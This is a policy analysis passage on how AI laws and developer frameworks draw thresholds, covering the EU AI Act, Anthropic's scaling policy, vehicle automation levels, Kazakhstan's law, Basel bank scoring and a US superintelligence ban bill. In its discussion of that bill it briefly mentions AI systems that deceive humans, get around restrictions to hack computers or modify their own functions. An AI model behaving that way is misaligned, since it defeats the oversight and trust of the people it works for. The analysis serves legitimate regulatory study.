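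A rebuttable presumption lets a developer show that an agent is harmless despite its score. Suppose the company in the example uses the low cut-off, and developers successfully defend 150 of the 196 harmless agents and one of the 18 dangerous ones. That leaves 3 misses and 46 false alarms, compared with 8 misses and 49 false alarms at the high cut-off, though it doesn't account for the work of preparing and checking the evidence. Developers tend to know more about their agents than a regulator does, so it makes sense for them to supply that evidence.

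This kind of presumption can't help with dangerous agents below the cut-off, because nobody has a reason to challenge a favourable result. A regulator would need a separate power to bring those agents under the rule. Schauer notes that widening a rule seems to assert more authority than narrowing it. A restaurant owner who admits a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign will surprise fewer people than a police officer who uses the same sign to remove a pig.

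### Thresholds on risk or on capability

A regulator could set the cut-off on the estimated risk itself rather than on a proxy. Koessler and colleagues outline such a threshold for cybercrime, under which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Capability thresholds, like those in the developers' frameworks described earlier, are based on what a model can do. The EU AI Act has a threshold based on the computing power used in training, which is further removed from harm. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to select models for closer scrutiny.

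Risk thresholds can apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separately chosen capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one area than in the other. They also leave developers free to find the cheapest effective safeguards. And if a company has to state in advance how much risk is acceptable, it can't wait until it sees an estimate to decide what is acceptable.

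The main objection to a risk limit is that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of AI systems. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour, but AI developers have few past incidents from which to estimate such a probability. A strict limit would also give developers a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty would make that easy.

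Better data would not settle where to put the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion per year for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds. Suppose a government would accept at most 0.05 additional successful attacks on power grids per year, and 50 groups each attempt one attack per year. The model could then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and evaluators can try to find the level of hacking ability that would raise it that much. If there were 500 groups, the limit would be 0.01 percentage points, and a much weaker model might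 exceed it. The capability threshold depends on the number of attackers, which intelligence agencies may know better than the developer.

Developers still mostly used capability thresholds in 2025 and 2026. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed that a risk threshold should lead different evaluators with the same resources to the same conclusion about a model. Many existing thresholds are too vague to pass this test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* objects that "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons describes a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

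*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect how likely it is. These thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests estimating risk more directly with Bayesian networks, which break an attack into linked events and give each a probability that depends on the others. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

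A developer's policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts a model in the critical tier if it would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's threat scenarios. This test avoids restricting a model just for having a worrying ability. But read literally, it could also exempt two equally dangerous models from different companies, since neither would uniquely enable the scenario.

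The choice of baseline causes a similar problem for any threshold on added risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines for a new model: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If a threshold lets each release add 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of a disaster, compared with the release before, ten releases can add one percentage point without any of them exceeding the threshold. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would prevent this.

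Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now combines capability thresholds with something closer to a standard. Under version 3.4, from July, a model crosses the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. The factors of five and two are definite, but deciding what is "plausible" or "substantial" takes judgment.

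The policy also recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once a model crosses a threshold, instead of meeting safety levels fixed in advance. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed one, or which safeguards will be enough.

Another reason for the change, according to GovAI, was that the burden of the old policy's safeguards and pauses gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The new approach weakens that incentive but makes the policy harder to enforce because, as Anthropic acknowledges, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. Anthropic would eventually like third parties to judge these arguments. GovAI notes that version 3.0 required independent review of Anthropic's risk reports only under narrow conditions. Since version 3.2 (April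 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request such a review.

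## How laws that speak of "varying levels of autonomy" draw their lines

The EU AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an AI system, which includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy". The Act does not list these levels, and a system needs only a little autonomy to meet the definition. The system's purpose mostly determines how strict the Act's duties are. Laws on self-driving vehicles, Kazakhstan's AI law and a bill in the US Congress come closer to using an agency profile, because they refer to levels or traits of the system itself.

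### The seven elements of the EU definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it adopted in July of that year, divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements:

| Element | What it takes to meet it |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | running on hardware and software |
| Varying levels of autonomy | some reasonable degree of independence |
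| Adaptiveness after deployment | nothing, because this element is optional |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | goals that a developer set or that one can deduce from behaviour |
| Inference | working out how to generate outputs, using AI techniques |
| Outputs | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for example |
| Influence on an environment | an effect on physical objects or digital spaces |

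Recital 12, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", along with an ability to operate without human intervention. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition, but this excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. It says "some reasonable degree" of independence is enough, but doesn't explain how much is reasonable.

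A system can therefore qualify even if a person has to start it each time. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis after a doctor types in a patient's symptoms has some independence, because the doctor didn't control the output or specify exactly what it should be.

Adaptiveness means that a system can learn and change its behaviour while in use. Under the definition, a system "may" have this ability but doesn't need it, so a model that stays fixed after training also qualifies.

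All four example systems seem to meet the autonomy condition. Even ChatGPT-3.5, which has the lowest level, a 2, composes its own answers. The difference between a 2 and a 4 has no effect at this stage, because the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" sets only a minimum.

### Inference as the main filter

Ordinary software also meets the minimum level of autonomy. When someone enters a column of numbers into a spreadsheet, the program produces a total that nobody specified. The Commission excludes standard spreadsheets because they follow fixed rules written by people and do not infer how to generate their outputs, not because they fall below this minimum.

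Inference in this sense includes how developers built the system as well as what it does in use. The Commission recognises two families of techniques. One is machine learning, and the other is reasoning from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as in early programs for medical diagnosis. It also lists four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition:

- tools that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods
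- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database
- classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules of thumb to a problem
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast

The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches possible moves and rates positions without having learned from data. Such a program picks its moves as independently as AlphaGo does and also affects only a board, so both would probably get the same levels of autonomy and efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. But only AlphaGo would be an AI system under the Act, because it learned to play from data.

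In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On “AI systems”*, the law firm Linklaters argues that the account of autonomy in the Commission's guidelines doesn't distinguish AI from other software, because most programs run without human intervention once someone has written them. It finds "logic-based" unclear because all programs use logic, and it considers the exclusion of optimisation odd because many AI tools solve optimisation problems. The Commission also excludes some machine learning inside weather models, which seems to depend on what the system is for rather than how it works. Linklaters would have preferred a presumption that, for now, only certain technologies, such as machine learning, count as AI.

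The Commission says that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because a system's independence comes from its ability to infer. On that reading, a word processor that runs by itself is not autonomous in the relevant sense. The inference condition would therefore already exclude almost everything that the autonomy condition excludes.

There are other reasons to keep the definition loose. A fixed list of techniques could soon be out of date, and Linklaters accepts that no bright line between AI and traditional software is possible. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. Most AI systems have no duties under the Act, so the maker of a borderline product often doesn't need to know whether it counts as AI. Linklaters also expects that systems sophisticated enough for the regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

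Credit scoring may be an exception. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and lenders have long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for it. The guidelines name logistic regression in their passage on established methods that fall outside the definition, although that passage is mainly about optimisation. If a court read it broadly, a lender that replaced its regression with a neural network would take on the high-risk duties, even if both models rejected the same applicants.

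### The OECD's wording and its American versions

The phrase comes from the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, which defined an AI system and then added in a separate sentence that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". In November 2023, the OECD reworded that sentence to say that different AI systems vary in their autonomy and in their adaptiveness after deployment. The phrase makes sense as a description of AI systems in general, since a chatbot and a self-driving car differ in autonomy. The EU used it to describe each individual system, where it makes less sense because a single system may have only one level. Reading the phrase as "some autonomy" solves that problem.

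California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, similarly defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to generate outputs. Here too, the level of autonomy does not affect who has duties. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

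Autonomy matters more in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a model, acting without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers have to assess whether their models could contribute to such an incident, so they assess autonomy after the law applies to them.

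Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, and a Texas law from 2025 borrow most of the OECD's definition but leave out autonomy. The omission probably makes little difference to which systems they cover, since nearly all systems that infer how to generate outputs would meet such a weak condition.

### Grading by use

The EU AI Act assigns systems to risk tiers mainly by use. It prohibits some practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and has transparency rules for a few other kinds. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. A system is also normally high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list that includes uses in education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

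There is an exemption for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. It covers four kinds of system:

- those that perform a narrow procedural task
- those that improve the result of work a person has already done
- those that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment or influencing it without proper review
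- those that do preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their job performance.

Three hypothetical recruitment tools show how this works. The first converts applicants' CVs into a common format, which is a narrow procedural task, so it is probably exempt. The second ranks applicants for a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. It has low autonomy, but it is high-risk because it evaluates people. The third is an agent that arranges interviews, writing to applicants and changing calendars without approval. It is the most autonomous of the three, but it is probably exempt if it only schedules interviews.

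This order makes sense if the purpose is to protect applicants. A biased ranking could keep someone from getting a job even though a recruiter makes the final decision, while a scheduling mistake is usually easy to fix. But the order would change if the purpose were to keep agents from doing unexpected things with a company's email. The scheduling agent could send private information to the wrong person, and a classification based on recruitment decisions doesn't measure that danger.

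The level of autonomy matters more within the high-risk tier. Under Article 14, human oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If a bank's credit tool only advises a loan officer, the officer may need training in when to disagree with it. If the tool rejects applicants automatically, the bank may need alerts, regular checks of rejected cases and a way to stop the system. The European Commission also tells providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design oversight and other safeguards. The Act doesn't specify which measures each level requires, so the oversight requirement works as a standard rather than a bright-line rule.

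When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously the systems act and whether a person can override them. Autonomy is also among the criteria for designating general-purpose models under Article 51 and Annex XIII.

The order these rules give the four example systems has little to do with their profiles. AlphaGo plays Go, which is not on any list of high-risk uses. Being able to do many things does not by itself make ChatGPT-3.5 or Claude high-risk, but a company that built a service for ranking job applicants on either one would be providing a high-risk system. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, but it would mostly come under EU vehicle law, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to that law.

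### The changes of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The applicant-ranking tool in the example above is still classified as high-risk, but its provider has until December 2027 to meet the requirements. The EU attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to comply.

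The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, because the old one risked putting too many systems in the high-risk tier. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience don't count, even inside a regulated product. For example, an AI system that assigns lifts to passengers to shorten their waits has no safety function, although it makes every decision by itself. A system that makes only one simple kind of decision, to keep the doors open when it detects a person in the doorway, does have one.

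*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the EU moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sectoral law, rather than the AI Act, takes the lead, because it worried that its machinery regulation and the Act would overlap. Cars were already in that part. Two industrial robots with the same autonomy as a software agent may therefore face different rules from the agent, and someone who knew only the three systems' agency profiles could not tell why.

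According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026 for AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. An image generator that responds only to prompts can violate this prohibition as easily as an agent that works alone.

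### Levels of driving automation in vehicle law

Vehicle law uses levels more directly. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, from which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels of autonomy, runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At level 4, no one needs to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car can drive wherever a person could.

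California's rules for autonomous vehicles refer to the scale by name and define the vehicles they cover as those at levels 3 to 5. To test a vehicle without a driver inside, a company must certify that the vehicle meets level 4 or 5. In 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes, with one set of criteria for level 2 systems and a broader set for levels 3 to 5.

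Germany has rules that closely match two of the levels without naming them. Since 2017, drivers have been allowed to look away from the road while a sufficiently automated system drives, but they must stay alert enough to take over. A 2021 law allows vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres remotely. The EU's rules for approving new vehicles similarly require automated vehicles to have a system that monitors whether the driver is available, but do not require one in fully automated vehicles, which do not need a driver.

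In these laws, a higher level of autonomy can replace one duty, such as monitoring the driver, with another, such as remote supervision, rather than only adding duties. A single risk score would be a poor way to choose between the two, because the choice depends on who has to respond when something goes wrong.

A vehicle's level is also a poor guide to its safety. A 10-mile-per-hour shuttle on a university campus can be level 4, while a car on a motorway with a supervising driver is level 2. The shuttle has more autonomy but can do much less damage. Vehicle laws therefore require evidence of safety in addition to the level. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the levels. Its test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene.

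Legal levels of autonomy suit driving better than they suit AI agents. All the vehicles perform the same task, and the law already made the driver responsible for it, so legislators could define each level by how much of the driver's job the vehicle takes over. An agent that answers email, writes code and buys supplies takes over parts of several jobs, and may need approval for purchases but not for code. To assign it a single legal level of autonomy, someone would first have to decide which of those tasks determines the level.

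### Kazakhstan's three classes of autonomy

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies levels of autonomy to AI systems in general. The president signed the law in November 2025, and the accounting firm EY (2025) gives its starting date as 18 January 2026. In the unofficial English translation, Article 17 divides systems into three classes:

| Class | What the system does | What a person can do |
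|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | offers recommendations, forecasts or options | always makes the final choice and acts on it |
| Medium autonomy | makes decisions by itself | can correct or cancel them |
| High autonomy | makes decisions by itself | has no possible way to correct or cancel them |

ChatGPT-3.5 fits the low class if people decide what to do with its answers. The other three systems are harder to place because "cancel" could mean two things. If being able to stop the system is enough, then AlphaGo, Claude and the Waymo car are all in the medium class, along with nearly every other agent that has an off switch. If a person must be able to reverse each decision, the Waymo car could be in the high class, since nobody can undo a swerve. Claude's class would then depend on its tools, because a user can restore an edited file from a backup but can't unsend most emails.

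Tengrinews' *New law comes into force in Kazakhstan* quotes the digital ministry as saying that the classes range from systems with human involvement to "fully autonomous solutions". This description doesn't settle whether being able to stop a system counts as being able to cancel its decisions. If it does, a Waymo car would not meet the law's definition of high autonomy, even though it is fully autonomous in the everyday sense.

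Lawyers writing for the legal publisher Chambers and Partners warn of an "autonomy trap" for recommender systems on content platforms and online marketplaces. A shopping site's software recommends products and the customer decides what to buy, which suggests low autonomy. But the software also selects which products the customer sees, usually without anyone checking. How the software is classified therefore depends on whether the relevant decision is the purchase or the selection of products.

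Article 17 of Kazakhstan's law creates a class of highly autonomous systems but attaches no duties to it, because the law leaves the special rules for these systems to other legislation. The classification therefore has little effect for now. An owner's duty to keep documentation depends on how much the system affects security, people's rights and public order.

The law also has a scale of minimal, medium and high risk, on which owners classify their own systems. Keeping this scale separate from the autonomy scale avoids assuming that autonomy and risk rise together. However, the risk classes depend on what would happen if the system were disrupted or shut down. That test is sensible for software that runs a power grid but works badly for an agent that might flood a government website with false reports, because the agent would be dangerous while running and stopping it would harm nobody.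 Read literally, the law could put that agent in the minimal-risk class.

### Precursor traits in an American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of cognitive work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The first definition resembles the top of a generality scale, while the second is closer to a particular route to harm.

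An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by also covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of domains or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference between matching and exceeding human performance could matter a great deal for a system near the line, especially since that performance varies and neither version, as described, specifies which humans to compare against.

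The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, the bill lists six such characteristics, and any one of them is enough to trigger the ban. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

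This is a set of gates, like the rule that puts an agent in the top tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the traits. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The magazine Reason notes that the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

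Schlangen objects that the ban would cover AI that people already use. This is a strong point about the bill's scope, because its sponsors said when announcing it that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. The objection may matter less to the sponsors, who want to stop the most advanced development now. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. If courts read the traits broadly, the ban could reach much further than Casar suggested.

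Deception is the clearest example of the problem. ChatGPT-3.5 can write a convincing lie on request. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the ban would cover this old chatbot, despite its modest levels on every dimension. The ban might not cover the Waymo car, which has higher autonomy and efficacy but none of the five traits in these reports, unless updating its own software counts as modifying its functions. A narrower rule could cover only systems that deceive their operators without being told to, and do so often enough for a test to detect it.

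The first trait has a similar problem of degree. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen considers it debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research uses a specific figure, a doubling in the pace of progress, which may be hard to measure but gives evaluators a definite criterion.

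Requiring two or more traits would make the ban cover fewer harmless systems, but it would also exempt a system whose only trait was the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. That ability could be catastrophic by itself, so it is a good candidate for triggering the ban alone. The capacity to deceive seems more dangerous in combination, for instance in a system that can also modify itself, but the bill treats the two abilities the same way.

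According to Stan, a separate provision would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A developer can check that number before training begins, but the traits may become apparent only after the system is built and tested, when developing it would already have violated the ban.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The September text offers little help in drafting such a bill because, as Reason points out, it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

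## Designating systems by several criteria at once

Legislators who can't reduce several criteria to one formula can list them in the law and let an authority designate the firms, models or systems that fall under stricter duties. The EU AI Act combines this approach with a numerical threshold for the most capable AI models, and its criteria include autonomy and access to tools. Regulators have more experience with designating banks, online platforms and insurers, and some of those firms have challenged the decisions in court.

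### The compute presumption in Article 51

The AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose model providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

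High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Testing every model against these would be slow, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes this quantity, called training compute, as one of several approximations of what a model can do.

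Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. A typical language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is only a third of the threshold. But Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute, and that many other models were probably above the threshold. The presumption can therefore miss a leading model while covering many weaker ones.

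Under Recital 111, the estimate has to include the operations used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations in its main run and another 2 × 10^24 on the other two would exceed the threshold.

*Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the procedure, says the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that a wasteful training run produced a model far less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently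 substantiated, the model stays in the class.

Such arguments should become more common, because the bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

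### Annex XIII has criteria but no weights

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what it must take into account:

| Point | Criterion |
|---|---|
| (a) | number of parameters |
| (b) | quality or size of the data set |
| (c) | training compute, or related estimates such as cost, time or energy |
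| (d) | types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences |
| (e) | benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to |
| (f) | impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users |
| (g) | number of registered end users |

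Point (e) covers much of an agency profile. It lists autonomy, the number of tasks (which resembles generality) and access to tools (which is part of efficacy). Goal complexity has no clear counterpart, although a benchmark could measure it.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act gives no weights or formula for combining its seven criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission doesn't have to say how many users make up for a low level of autonomy. Equal weights would be a poor way to fill this gap. Points (a) to (c), which cover parameters, training data and compute, would get three sevenths of the weight, although they are closely related because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Autonomy would share one seventh with everything else in point (e).

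The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Article 51 still requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact standard, so a simple model that checks a server all day without supervision would not qualify on autonomy alone.

Autonomy could plausibly determine which of two otherwise similar models the Commission designates. Suppose both took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and have 20,000 business users, but one answers questions while the other works for days using tools. The Commission could designate only the second. Its developer could have calculated the training compute in advance but could not have predicted the result of an overall assessment. The Commission also calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

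The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII by early December 2026. The Act also requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection, but none appears to be public. Some models are still in this class, presumably because of their training compute. The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of such models extra questions.

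One likely reason for the lack of designations is that the compute threshold already covers most leading models. Another is that the Commission gave reviewing that threshold priority over the systemic-risk criteria in an internal note in February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The office also has few people to make detailed assessments, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

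Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediary services of all sizes, but it reserves designation, which brings stricter duties, for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That threshold does not take autonomy into account. The designation therefore does not show whether the model behind ChatGPT meets the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

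### The Basel score for global banks

Bank supervisors use a published formula to combine their criteria into a single score. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, uses this score to identify banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks have to hold extra capital. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

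It has five categories, each with a weight of 20 percent:

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | total exposures, including those off the balance sheet |
| Cross-border activity | claims and liabilities in other countries |
| Interconnectedness | assets and liabilities within the financial system, securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | payments, assets in custody, underwriting, trading volume |
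| Complexity | privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, certain securities holdings |

For each indicator, supervisors divide a bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks around the world. They combine these shares into one share for each category, then average the five:

score in basis points = 10,000 × (s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5) / 5

Here s_1 to s_5 are the bank's shares in the five categories, written as decimals, and 100 basis points equal 1 percent. A bank reaches the cut-off at 130 basis points. The same figure appears in the American version of the rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

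The Basel Committee divides banks above the cut-off into buckets 100 points wide. Banks scoring from 130 to 229 need extra capital worth 1 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The next four buckets require 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 percent. The Committee originally left the fifth bucket empty and will add another if a bank enters it, so that even the largest bank has a reason not to become more systemically important.

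Supervisors can also overrule the formula. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, they may place a bank in a bucket even though its score is above or below the relevant threshold. The Committee expects them to do this only in exceptional cases and to support it with documented evidence.

The formula needs such an exception. In 2013, the Committee found that substitutability affected the scores of banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than intended, so it capped that category at 500 basis points. Because the category counts for a fifth of the total, it can add at most 100 points. A bank that carried out all the payments, custody, underwriting and trading in the sample but scored zero in the other categories would score 100, which is below the cut-off, so only supervisory judgment could put it on the list.

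### A Basel-style score for developers of AI agents

The Basel method can't use agency levels directly. A bank can have 4 percent of the world's cross-border lending, but a developer can't have 4 percent of the world's autonomy, because ordinal levels have no meaningful total. A regulator would have to choose things it can count. Suppose it chose five and compared two developers:

| Category | What the regulator counts | Developer A's share | Developer B's share |
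|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | agent runs without human approval | 10% | 0% |
| Efficacy | irreversible actions | 4% | 6% |
| Goal complexity | tasks longer than a working day | 2% | 0% |
| Generality | tasks outside the agent's main field | 1% | 0% |
| Reach | people who use the agents | 0.5% | 0% |
| Score | | 350 points | 120 points |

Developer A's shares add up to 17.5 percent. A fifth of that is 3.5 percent, or 350 basis points, which would put A in the third Basel bucket. Developer B might sell agents that open and close valves in chemical plants. A technician approves each action, and there are so few technicians that B's share of users rounds to zero. B's 6 percent share of irreversible actions is larger than A's, but a fifth of it is only 120 basis points, too low for B to be designated. With nothing in the other categories, B would need 6.5 percent of all irreversible actions to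 reach the cut-off.

That result follows from averaging, and the regulator could change it by adding a gate, such as a review of any developer whose agents take more than 5 percent of irreversible actions. Using relative shares causes other problems. If every developer's agents took twice as many irreversible actions next year, no score would change, even though the potential for harm might have doubled.

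A developer's score can also rise because of changes at other firms, even if the developer changes nothing itself. If a competitor with 10 percent of all irreversible actions closed down and nobody replaced its agents, B's share would grow from 6 to 6.67 percent. B's score would rise to 133, and B would become a designated firm.

Relative shares also limit how many firms can qualify. All the scores in the sample add up to at most 10,000, so no more than 76 firms can score 130 or higher. If 200 developers each ran equally dangerous agents at the same scale, each would score 50 and none would be designated.

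A company's share of the total is a good measure of how much others depend on it. If one company runs a tenth of the world's agents, a failure there could disrupt many customers at once, and its rivals might not have room for them. Absolute counts are better for measuring accident risk, because a valve opened by mistake is just as dangerous when other companies also make valve agents. The American rules for banks use relative share to decide which banks are covered, but to set the capital requirement they also use a second score with fixed conversion factors, which can rise as a bank grows even if its share stays the same.

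Outsiders can check the Basel method, which gives it a clear advantage over Annex XIII. With the 2025 list of banks, the Basel Committee published the global totals, each bank's indicators, the cut-off and the bucket thresholds. A bank just above the cut-off can see which part of its business put it there.

### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", firms whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. A firm has to meet three criteria, and the law attaches a numerical presumption to each:

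- It has a significant impact on the EU market if it provides the same platform service in at least three member states and has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
- Its service is an important gateway if it had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year.
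- Its position is entrenched and durable if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A market value of a trillion euros therefore doesn't make up for having too few users. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but only to support one of seven criteria.

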